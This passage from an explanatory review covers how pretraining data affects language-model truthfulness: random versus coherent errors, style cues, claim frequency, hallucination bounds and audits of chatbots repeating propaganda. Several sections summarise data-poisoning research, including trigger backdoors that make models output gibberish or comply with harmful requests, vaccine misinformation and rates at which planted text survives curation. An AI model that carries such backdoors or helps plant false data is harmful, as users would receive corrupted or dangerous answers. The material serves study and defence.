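A low share matters less if people see only the most probable answer. In the example with four errors, the right answer is four times as probable as any wrong one, so software that always chooses the most probable answer would be right every time. Software that draws answers at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots often do, would be wrong half the time. Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write solutions to 500 problems, choosing the most probable token at each step. Models trained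 with random errors solved 52.8 per cent, and those trained with coherent errors solved 35.5 per cent. Part of this gap may come from random errors splitting their probability among different wrong answers, and not from any preference for the truth.

### Two failed tests of a compression explanation

Krestnikov's original explanation was that models favour whatever compresses well. Lowering the loss amounts to finding a shorter code for the text. A model can encode all the right solutions with one set of rules, but it has to store every random error separately. A coherent false rule is about as short as the true one, so compression gives no reason to favour either. If this explanation is correct, the preference for truth should grow steadily as the false system becomes harder to describe.

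One test gave each type of problem several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. In the smallest model, going from one rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47.0 to 79.1 per cent, and ten rules raised it to 90.1. Pair accuracy rose because the model was dividing the same probability among more wrong answers. The share barely changed between one rule and two, from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent, and fell to 38.7 with ten. An earlier version of the paper treated the jump in pair accuracy as its main evidence.

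The other test used a single false rule, which added a number from a table of $L$ entries to the correct product, so a longer table made a longer rule. At 86 million parameters, as the table grew from one entry to 64, the right answer's share against the one wrong answer in the corpus rose from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent, but its share against all the wrong answers the table could produce fell from 55.6 to 51.3 per cent. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the preference depends on the length of the false rule, and now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments, not as a mechanism they measured.

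The version with one entry is also an exception to the main result. It always adds the same number, so it is as coherent as a false rule can be, but the right answer's share was still above 50 per cent at every model size. The rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has no explanation for why this should matter. In another variant, solutions with coherent errors also included steps that checked the result against other kinds of mathematics, and pair accuracy rose to between 60.5 and 70.9 per cent. Krestnikov did not measure the right answer's share in this variant, so the rise is only weak evidence that a false rule does worse when other parts of the text conflict with it.

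### Wrong answers that follow a pattern

Another experiment kept the list of possible wrong answers fixed, at about 17.5 per problem, and changed only how the program chose which one to print. In one corpus, it chose at random. In another, it used the last digit of a number in the problem to look up an offset in a ten-entry table, then added that offset to the correct product. If the digit was 4 and the offset for 4 was 6, a correct product of 98 became 104. The model can learn this pattern. In two harder versions, the lookup used the sum of two or three last digits.

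| How the program chose the wrong answer | Share, 418 million parameters | Share, 474 million | Share, 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By the sum of three digits | 47.6% | 48.8% | not run |
| By the sum of two digits | 48.6% | 49.2% | not run |
| By one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| One false rule for every problem | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.3% |

The right answer received about 55 per cent of the probability when the wrong answer was chosen at random, and about 43 per cent when the choice followed a pattern the model could easily learn. Even with the pattern, the model with 474 million parameters favoured the right answer over the wrong answer that the pattern selected, giving it an average of 65.1 per cent of the probability when only those two were compared. Together, the averages of 43 and 65.1 per cent imply that roughly 23 per cent of the probability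 was on the wrong answer that the pattern selected and a third was on other wrong answers.

The low share might therefore mean that the model had moved towards the false system, or that it had become less sure of the arithmetic. Krestnikov could not tell which, because the models had been deleted and only ratios of probabilities kept. The random and patterned corpora also contained different problems, so the model may have learned arithmetic better from one than from the other.

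All of these models are far smaller than current commercial ones, and most of the evidence comes from artificial mathematics. Model design may also matter, since a model with 413 million parameters and an older architecture gave the right answer only 51.2 per cent of the time against random errors. Nobody can compute the share for most ordinary text, because that would require a list of every false claim a writer might have made. The contrast between random and coherent errors is better supported than any explanation of it.

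### How often each claim appears

When a training set contains equal numbers of true and false solutions, and the false ones all follow the same rule, a model gives the higher probability to each kind about equally often. When most of the solutions are false, it usually gives the false one the higher probability. Krestnikov's smallest model did so on 72 per cent of problems when 60 per cent of the solutions were false, and on 90 per cent when 80 per cent were false. A model that matched the training frequencies perfectly would have done so on every problem in both cases.

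Even when random errors outnumbered correct solutions, the right answer could still be the most probable single answer, because the wrong answers divided their share of the probability among them. When each correct solution came with four different random errors, the right answer made up 20 per cent of the solutions but received 36.1 per cent of the probability in the 86-million-parameter model. The wrong answers shared the remaining 63.9 per cent.

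In larger corpora, the link between frequency and learning is weaker. *LMEnt* (2025) counted how often a fact's subject and answer appeared in the same passage during a stretch of pretraining, and tested whether the model could answer a question about the fact before and after. Models learned 8 per cent of facts with only 1 to 10 such passages, and forgot 5.2 per cent of facts with more than a thousand.

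Frequency also affects how easily a prompt can override what a model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports tests of 31 models in which the prompt contradicted a fact from training, for example by naming a different city as Poland's capital. The models tended to give the memorised answer more often when the subject was common in the training data. The size of the effect varied between models, and rephrasing the question could change the result substantially. A common falsehood may therefore be harder to correct through the prompt, although the tests used true facts and false corrections.

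Overall frequency is not quite what a model learns, because it predicts each token from the text before it. Suppose that 60 per cent of the documents on a subject are formal and 40 per cent informal, and that a false claim appears in 10 per cent of the formal ones and 60 per cent of the informal ones. Its overall frequency is

$$0.6\times 0.1+0.4\times 0.6=0.30.$$

But the loss is lowest if the model gives the claim a probability of 0.1 after formal text and 0.6 after informal text. The model could then answer the same question correctly or wrongly depending on how somebody phrased it.

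### Style and spelling

Models also learn more readily from some kinds of writing than from others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, such as birth dates and employers. For each person, five texts in one style stated the first set and five in another style stated the second. The researchers finetuned LLaMA-2-7B, a pretrained model, on all these texts and checked which set it assigned a higher probability.

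The model favoured the newspaper version over the novel version in 63.9 per cent of cases, and over the social media version in 60.7 per cent. It favoured correctly spelled texts over badly spelled ones in 59.5 per cent. It showed little preference between newspapers and scientific reports. The results varied considerably by type of fact. For example, the model favoured newspapers over novels for 80.1 per cent of birth dates but only 55.0 per cent of employers.

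When Li and colleagues rewrote the test statements in the style of a novel, the model still favoured the newspaper facts 64.8 per cent of the time, which suggests that it did not favour them only because the original statements resembled newspaper writing. The preference for newspapers over social media also appeared in three other models, two of them Chinese, and was stronger in larger models of the Pythia family.

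Their explanation is that formal texts in the pretraining corpus agree with other texts more often, so a model learns to treat formality as a sign that a claim will recur. To test this, they added plainly written texts supporting one side or the other for some of the people, then checked which side the model preferred for the remaining people. The preference for newspapers disappeared when the added texts supported newspapers and novels equally, and it reversed when nine out of ten supported the novels. Results were similar when each text began with an invented source name.

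The cue is therefore agreement with other documents, which is only an indirect sign of truth. It helps when false claims appear mostly in careless or fictional writing, but a false story written as a news report would get the same advantage as a true one. Good spelling may also become a weaker cue as AI models write more of the web's text, because they rarely misspell words whether or not their claims are true. The researchers used artificial people and texts and measured the preference through finetuning, so they did not show that it forms this way during pretraining.

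### The kind of author a text suggests

Style may be part of a broader cue about who wrote the text. Joshi, Rando and colleagues proposed in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) that models group authors who are reliable on many subjects, such as the BBC and the *New York Times*, into a "truthful persona". A model would then infer which persona probably wrote a new text and continue it accordingly. This would explain how a model could learn to separate true from false claims without labels.

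To look for such an inference, they gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a small finetuned model, and trained a simple classifier on its internal state before it began to answer. The classifier predicted whether its answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 65 per cent. This was better than guessing, so the question alone carried some information about whether the answer would be true, but far from enough to predict it reliably.

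They then finetuned Alpaca on true answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. Truthfulness rose from 39.0 to 74.4 per cent according to an automatic grader, and from 31.7 to 58.0 per cent according to people. The test questions were about other facts, so Alpaca can't have learned their answers directly from the finetuning set. Finetuning on false answers reduced truthfulness, and finetuning on two ordinary question-answering sets didn't improve it.

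Alpaca may have picked up a shortcut instead of a persona. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. This objection is strengthened by the later finding that true answers open with a negation four times as often as false ones. On misconceptions from a different test, finetuning on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54.2 to 59.4 per cent, well within the margin of error. But finetuning on false answers lowered it to 30.7 per cent, so something did carry over between the tests.

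A small experiment with invented arithmetic gives clearer evidence that the structure of a corpus matters. Joshi and colleagues gave each of four operations a true and a false meaning, so an author might correctly treat a symbol as addition or wrongly treat it as subtraction. They labelled every equation with its author and trained a small model on the equations. In one corpus, two authors were reliable on all four operations and a third was unreliable on all four. Other authors' equations covered only three of the operations. On the fourth, the model gave true answers for an author who had been reliable on the other three and false answers for one who had been unreliable.

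In the other corpus, the first three authors were each reliable on just two of the four operations, so reliability on one did little to predict reliability on the others. The model no longer generalised in this way, and gave mostly false answers even for the most reliable of the new authors. Both corpora contained the right answers, but only the first linked them to a recognisable group of authors. With the first corpus, the researchers could read both the true and the false answer from the model's internal state, which suggests that it computed both and then selected one based on the author.

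*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) found a similar process without author labels. The researchers trained a very small model on text in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false, which helped it predict what came next. Pretrained language models showed a pattern consistent with this. A page with several obvious errors could therefore make a model more likely to predict further errors.

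### Which errors average out

Scattered mistakes tend not to change a model's most probable answer if enough documents get the fact right. Suppose four pages give the correct year of a treaty and six others each give a different wrong year. A model that matches these frequencies assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct year and 0.1 to each wrong one, so its most probable answer is correct even though most of the pages are wrong. But if all six pages copied the same wrong year from one source, the model assigns that year a probability of 0.6, and its most probable answer is wrong.

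Many of Wikipedia's contradictions look like random slips, which tend to differ from one another. They can still coincide, because a date that is off by one year can only be a year early or a year late. And a singleton fact, which appears exactly once in the training data, has no other copies to outweigh an error. If the only page about a minor official gives the wrong birthplace, a model that learns any birthplace for that official will learn the wrong one.

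Documents that repeat a popular misconception or an outdated figure agree with one another, so these errors do not average out. The same is true of errors in copied text and machine-written pages, since one model may repeat a mistake across thousands of pages in slightly different words. Anyone who plants false pages can make them agree too. A model can still use style and authorship to discount such claims if they appear mainly in text that looks unreliable, as many superstitions do, but not if reputable-looking sources repeat them.

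A larger corpus does not solve this problem. With a hundred pages about the treaty, scattered errors would be less likely to produce a tie or a chance majority for one wrong year. But if 60 of those pages had copied the faulty source, the model would still assign the wrong year a probability of 0.6.

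## How few false documents can change a model's answers?

In the treaty example, six pages copied from one faulty source outweighed four accurate pages, regardless of how much text the corpus held on other subjects. Documents that repeat a false claim can therefore be a negligible share of a corpus and still make up most of the text on their subject. The number of false documents needed to change an answer seems to depend largely on how much accurate text the corpus has on the same subject.

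### Share of the corpus and share of the subject

Suppose that 50 pages of 500 tokens each make the same false claim. Together they hold 25,000 tokens, or 0.0000007 per cent of the filtered DCLM corpus. If $k$ false pages and $m$ accurate pages address the same point, the false ones make up a share

$$s=\frac{k}{k+m}$$

of the relevant text. With $k=50$, this share varies enormously:

| Accurate pages on the point | False share of the relevant pages |
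|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 91% |
| 500 | 9% |
| 50,000 | 0.1% |

A model predicts each token from the text before it, so pages about football have little effect on what it predicts after the name of a minor official. If 50 pages made a false claim and the model matched the frequencies in its training data exactly, it would give that claim a probability of 0.91 when there were five accurate pages on the same subject and 0.001 when there were 50,000.

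Enlarging the corpus helps only if the new text covers the point in question. If the corpus doubles in size but the new pages are on other subjects, the figure stays at 91 per cent. Even doubling the accurate pages from five to ten lowers it only to 83 per cent.

The absolute number of false pages matters because a model often fails to learn a claim it has seen only a few times, as the *LMEnt* results showed. But someone who plants false pages can repeat the claim as often as necessary.

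### A trigger phrase with no competing text

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested what happens when the number of harmful documents stays fixed while the corpus grows. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and measured the effect of training alone, without live search. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each corpus included 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents in which random tokens followed a trigger phrase.

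Souly and colleagues tried to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They measured this with perplexity, which is $e^{L}$ for an average loss $L$ and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack did not work with 100.

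The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The percentage fell by a factor of about 22, but the effect stayed much the same. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models offset the dilution by learning from fewer examples. The lack of competing examples probably matters too, although the experiments did not isolate it. The clean text presumably never contained the trigger, so the harmful documents were the only evidence of what should follow it, however much clean text the researchers added.

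The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in finetuning. Souly and colleagues finetuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the trigger worked.

Souly and colleagues made models produce gibberish, switch from English to German, and comply with harmful requests, but only when someone entered a trigger. They did not try to make a model assert a false claim, though some later accounts treat 250 documents as enough to give a model any false belief. A false belief about vaccines would have to show up in answers to ordinary questions, on which the corpus already holds a great deal of text. The paper leaves open whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

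It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. When the researchers kept training the language-switching models on clean text, the trigger gradually worked less often. They did not test whether it would still work after the finetuning and other late training stages of a commercial model.

### Vaccine misinformation in a medical corpus

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in *Nature Medicine*, comes closer to testing false beliefs. Alber, Yang and colleagues altered The Pile, a public corpus that includes medical collections such as the research database PubMed, and compared models trained on the altered text with models trained on the original. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with vaccine misinformation written by an AI model. The false text came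 to 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each.

The altered model produced 4.8 per cent more harmful content than the clean one, so it had not simply switched to the false account. The increase is modest, but any measurable effect is striking because accurate writing about vaccines is plentiful.

The false text made up 0.001 per cent of the corpus but a much larger share of the text about vaccines. If one token in 10,000 in The Pile concerned vaccines, that would be ten million tokens, and the million false ones would make up roughly a tenth of the text on the subject. The one-in-10,000 figure is an assumption, but any realistic value would give a share far above 0.001 per cent. A result stated as a percentage of the corpus also does not establish whether 2,000 articles would have the same effect in a corpus ten times as large, because that would depend on how much of the additional text was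 about vaccines.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, notes that the altered models scored as well as before on the usual language benchmarks. This is unsurprising if the false articles covered a narrow subject, because few benchmark questions would touch on it. A developer who relied on average scores would have had no reason to suspect the data.

Alber and colleagues propose checking the model's answers instead, using a biomedical knowledge graph, which is a database of established relations between medical terms, such as which drug treats which disease. Their software flags medical statements in an answer that the graph does not support. According to the review, it caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful responses, and about four in five of its flags were correct.

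The check doesn't change the model's weights, so the false associations remain and the software must screen every answer. It also requires a trustworthy reference. Medicine has several, but no comparable database covers the local politics or recent battles that propaganda is often about. An outdated graph could also lead the software to flag a true new finding or pass an old claim that doctors have abandoned.

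### State media in Chinese-language text

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a source can make up a much larger share of the documents on one subject than of the whole corpus. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public pretraining corpus, for passages that matched text scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate was as high as 24 per cent.

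They then pretrained Llama-2-13b further on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons when asked in Chinese. If the articles had no effect, the figure would be about 50 per cent. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems.

This is direct evidence about training on a subject with plenty of competing text. But the 6,400 documents came after the rest of pretraining, so they may have had more influence than the same number scattered through the original corpus. Waight and colleagues also measured how favourable the answers were rather than whether they were false, so an accurate but one-sided answer would count as a shift.

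Commercial models show a similar pattern, although the cause is harder to isolate. Nine annotators compared Chinese and English answers without knowing which language each came from, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. When given the first half of distinctive state-media phrases, commercial models completed them 3 to 10 per cent of the time, which suggests they had seen the text in training. Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated this test on newer models and found substantially higher rates.

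### How much planted text survives curation

False pages on the web can affect pretraining only if they end up in the training corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would get that far. They simulated its passage through the public software that prepares web text for the Olmo 3 models. About 72 per cent of the planted passages survived the conversion of web pages into plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those also passed the filters. Together these rates imply that about 4 per cent of planted text would remain:

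$$0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.040.$$

The filters judge whole pages and reject most of them, so most of the loss would have occurred even if the text had not been planted. Ordinary text in the same positions passed the filters 7.2 per cent of the time, about as often as the planted text.

If the same 4 per cent applied to the roughly 40,000 Pravda articles that DFRLab found in Common Crawl, about 1,600 would remain, close to the 2,000 articles in the vaccine experiment. This is only a rough guide, because Graf and colleagues studied short passages on existing pages, and whole articles from a propaganda site could be removed more or less often. Their estimate also covers only one pipeline, and commercial developers may filter differently. The 1,600 articles would also be spread over hundreds of different stories, with only a few on each.

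### What the chatbot audits measure

In the experiments above, researchers changed a model's training text and looked for an effect. Auditors of commercial chatbots instead ask them about known falsehoods and count how often the chatbots repeat them. Most of these chatbots search the web while answering, so a wrong answer may come from a page the chatbot has just retrieved rather than from its training text.

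The most widely reported audit came from NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33 per cent of answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented the result as evidence that Pravda articles had entered the chatbots' training data.

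The audit could not show this, because it did not separate training from live search. Training also seems unlikely to explain most of the answers. Four months earlier, the whole Common Crawl archive contained only 37 articles from the network's English-language site. Developers may have collected more pages themselves or trained on the network's sites in other languages, but search is a simpler explanation for chatbots that had access to it.

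Other journalists have confused retrieval with training. A column in the Columbia Journalism Review, *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, says that information a chatbot takes in from the internet becomes part of the model's training data. But a page that a chatbot retrieves during a conversation becomes training data only if the developer later trains a model on it.

In a later report, *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35 per cent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year before. Over the same period, developers added web search, and the share of questions that the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero. NewsGuard attributes the rise in false claims to the addition of web search, so the audit mainly concerns live search.

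The headline omits that the share of correct responses also rose, from 51 to 65 per cent, if every response that neither repeated the false claim nor declined to answer rejected the claim. The chatbots were both right and wrong more often because they stopped declining to answer. When they did answer, they were less reliable than before, as the false share of those answers rose from 26 to 35 per cent.

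By January 2026 the rate was just over 28 per cent for 11 chatbots and ten false claims, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). These rates do not describe what an ordinary user would see, because NewsGuard's testers write prompts for three kinds of user, one of whom is trying to misuse the chatbot (NewsGuard, *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*).

### Deliberate seeding or missing coverage

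Critics of the March 2025 audit argue that chatbots repeat propaganda mainly where reliable sources are missing, in gaps they call data voids. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested this by putting 13 questions about Pravda claims to four chatbots with live search. The researchers asked each chatbot every question eight times, which produced 416 answers.

Only 21 answers, or 5 per cent, supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, but only four of them used it to support the claim. Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered. The researchers conclude that the chatbots used poor sources because better ones were not available. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers that flagged the claim as disinformation.

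The low rate is useful evidence against the more alarming reports, though it rests on only 13 questions. The argument about causes is weaker. The researchers reason that successful seeding would lead to Pravda citations on all kinds of questions, so they count finding them mostly on obscure ones as evidence against seeding. But false pages can most easily dominate a subject when there is little else on it, so seeding would also lead to citations mostly on obscure questions. Even in a data void, someone has to publish the propaganda that a search finds. The researchers accept that people may create some voids deliberately.

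The two explanations are therefore compatible, and the evidence on coverage fits both. News organisations had covered the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha heavily in many languages. Lawfare, an American national security publication, reports that when NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about the massacre, all but DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity.

At the other extreme, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examined subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 and 71 per cent of answers respectively. The study again tested live search. Its figures don't measure how often chatbots are wrong overall, because the researchers chose subjects that lacked reliable coverage and because a contested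 claim is not always false.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about false claims even after it had published articles on them, so missing coverage does not explain every failure. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 questions about that day's news. The chatbots must have relied on search, because the events were too recent for training. Many scored over 90 per cent on multiple-choice questions, but they became much less reliable when a question contained a slightly false premise, which can cause errors even if nobody has planted false information.

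### More recent audits

The think tank Demos tested how five models handled claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned Russian propaganda organisation founded by the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian-language news report, about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, 31 per cent used them without mentioning their source, and 52 per cent rebutted them.

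The Demos study is mainly about live search. One answer from a Mistral model confirmed a false story about senior Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power stations, and cited an article by the organisation as its source. Demos warns in particular about false material that chatbots find on credible-looking websites when they search. The 31 per cent is harder to interpret than the other figures, because an answer can draw on a claim without endorsing it. The failure rate is about 17 per cent if only clear support is counted, and 48 per cent if everything short of a rebuttal is counted.

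A joint test by NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR produced a more favourable result. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with internet access. The stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and the test ran in mid-July, so it measured live search and could show little about training.

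The chatbots correctly rejected the false stories about three-quarters of the time by NPR's fairly strict standard. An answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion, and mixed answers counted as failures. Meta AI, for example, presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France as the work of a French magazine, and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation.

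NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, which most earlier audits had not done. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The comparable measure for chatbots counted only answers that did not challenge the claim at all. On these measures, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often.

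Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, reach a similar conclusion from a larger, automated audit. They found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than previous work suggested. When chatbots do give the Kremlin's account, they question it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the higher earlier estimates mainly to small sets of questions. Their audit covers citations as well as claims, so it measures how chatbots use their sources and does not isolate the effect of training.

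| Audit | Subject of the questions | Answers that repeated or failed to reject the claim |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 stories from the Pravda network | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 questions on Pravda claims | 5% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news | 35% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Ten false claims in the news | over 28% |
| Demos, in InternetUA | Claims from one Russian organisation | about 17% |
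| NPR | 15 stories from three governments and their allies | about 25% |
| Global Disinformation Index | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | 70–71%, including contested claims |

The rates range from 5 to 71 per cent, and much of the spread probably comes from differences in the questions and in the definition of failure. The rates do not establish a trend, and none measures the share of falsehoods that a chatbot learned in training. Measuring that would require a test with search switched off.

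Accurate text may also change a model's answers. NPR reports that a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers have also found that adding fact-checking articles to a model's training data may greatly improve its answers on such questions. If a subject has 50 false pages and five accurate ones, adding 100 accurate pages would cut the false share from 91 to 32 per cent. The same 100 pages would make almost no difference if the subject already had 50,000 accurate pages.

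## Would a corpus without false statements make a truthful model?

A base model trained on a corpus with no false statements would still produce falsehoods. It could not learn misconceptions from it, but no corpus contains every fact, and the pretraining objective rewards a plausible guess where a fact is missing. Under strong assumptions, theorists have proved lower bounds on how often such a model must be wrong. A model can still avoid these errors by declining to answer when it lacks the fact.

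### Facts that follow no pattern

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) distinguishes systematic facts from arbitrary ones. A model can work out a systematic fact, such as 572 being less than 120,523, from rules it has learned. No such rule exists for an arbitrary fact. The paper's example is a post about what someone called Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday. A model not trained on the post cannot tell the true lunch from thousands of equally plausible ones.

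They then assume ideal conditions. The corpus is a random sample of documents from an unchanging source, each document states at most one arbitrary fact, and every statement is true. The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the source would state a fact that is not in the corpus. Nobody can observe this directly, but statisticians have a simple way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which goes back to Alan Turing:

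$$\text{missing mass}\approx\frac{\text{number of singleton facts}}{\text{number of documents in the corpus}}$$

This works because a document removed at random from the corpus can stand in for a new one. Its fact is missing from the remaining documents only if that fact was a singleton. If 200 of 1,000 documents state singleton facts, a new document has about a 20 per cent chance of stating a fact that the corpus lacks.

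Missing mass leads to errors if the model is calibrated. Calibration here means that if you group all the statements the model gives the same probability, the group's total probability matches how often those statements occur in the source. A model that only recited its 1,000 training documents would never be wrong, but it would not be calibrated, because it would give the statements in the corpus a total probability of 1 when they make up only about 80 per cent of what the source produces. A calibrated model has to put roughly the other 20 per cent on statements it has not seen. False statements about lunch vastly outnumber true ones and the model cannot tell them apart, so nearly all of that 20 per cent goes to falsehoods.

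Kalai and Vempala proved that, with high probability, a model's rate of false statements is at least the singleton share minus the model's miscalibration and two correction terms. The corrections are small when the corpus is large and falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. If half of all lunch posts state singleton facts, a calibrated model should be wrong about half of the lunches it describes.

The result does not apply equally to every subject. References to books and articles usually appear many times, because authors and indexes repeat them. The theory therefore does not explain why models invent references, although invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that such errors may have other causes, such as too little capacity to store every title.

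### Turning generation into a yes-or-no question

Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They reasoned that a model that outputs only valid statements must, in effect, be able to tell them from invalid ones. If making this distinction is hard, the model will generate errors.

They turn the model into a classifier and give it a test. Half of the test consists of valid statements drawn from the training text, and the other half consists of errors picked at random. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$ and rejects it otherwise. For any model, and any training text without errors,

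$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model outputs an error.
- $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ are the numbers of plausible statements that are valid and that are errors.
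- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements the classifier accepts and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

The proof counts two kinds of classifier mistake. One is accepting an error. If the classifier accepts $a$ errors, they add $a/(2|\mathcal E|)$ to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$, because each makes up $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ of the test. The classifier accepts an error only when the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, so the model outputs these $a$ errors with a total probability of at least $a/|\mathcal E|$, which is twice what they add to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$.

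The classifier may also wrongly reject valid statements. If the rejected valid statements make up a share $r$ of the training text, they add $r/2$ to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. The model gives all rejected statements a total probability of at least $r-\delta$. At most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ of this can be on valid statements, because there are at most $|\mathcal V|$ of them, each with probability at most $1/|\mathcal E|$. The rest, at least $r-\delta-|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$, must be on errors. Adding the results for the two kinds of mistake gives the inequality.

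### A worked example with birthdays

Suppose a source mentions 1,000 people's birthdays equally often, and the corpus happens to include only 800 of them. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 possible false ones. A calibrated model could give each of the 800 birthdays in the corpus a probability of 1 in 1,000. It would spread the remaining 20 per cent evenly over all 365 dates for each of the other 200 people, giving each combination of person and date a probability of 1 in 365,000.

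That is just below the classifier's threshold of 1 in 364,000, so the classifier rejects all these dates, including the 200 correct ones. The correct dates make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 0.1. The model and the text both give the known birthdays a total probability of 0.8, so $\delta$ is zero. The inequality becomes

$$\mathrm{err}\ge 2\times 0.1-\frac{1}{364}-0\approx 0.197.$$

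The model's true error rate is $0.2\times 364/365$, or 19.9 per cent, so the bound is nearly exact here.

Nobody knows how many birthdays are missing from a corpus, so Kalai and colleagues estimate the number from singletons, which are facts that appear only once. If 200 of the 1,000 birthday statements in a corpus are the only one about that person, a base model should be wrong on at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions, assuming that questions mention people as often as the source does. The model may well have memorised those 200 birthdays, so its errors need not be about those people. The singletons indicate how many other people the corpus left out, so a filter that deleted rare facts would lower the singleton count without making the model any better informed.

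The 20 per cent figure is only an estimate, because 1,000 statements are too few for the theorem to guarantee any errors. The full theorem subtracts a further term for chance variation, $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. At 1,000 examples this term is about 2.4, which makes the bound negative. With the same singleton share and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate would be 7.7 per cent for a million examples and 18 per cent for 100 million.

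### Why pretraining favours a guess

A base model guesses because the text it must predict contains an answer. Suppose an obituary is about to give someone's birthday, and the model has no information about the person. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, and the date counts as a single token, its loss will be $\ln 365$, or 5.9. If it puts 99 per cent on "unknown" and spreads the last 1 per cent over the dates, its loss will be 10.5. Pretraining therefore pushes the model towards guessing rather than outputting "unknown".

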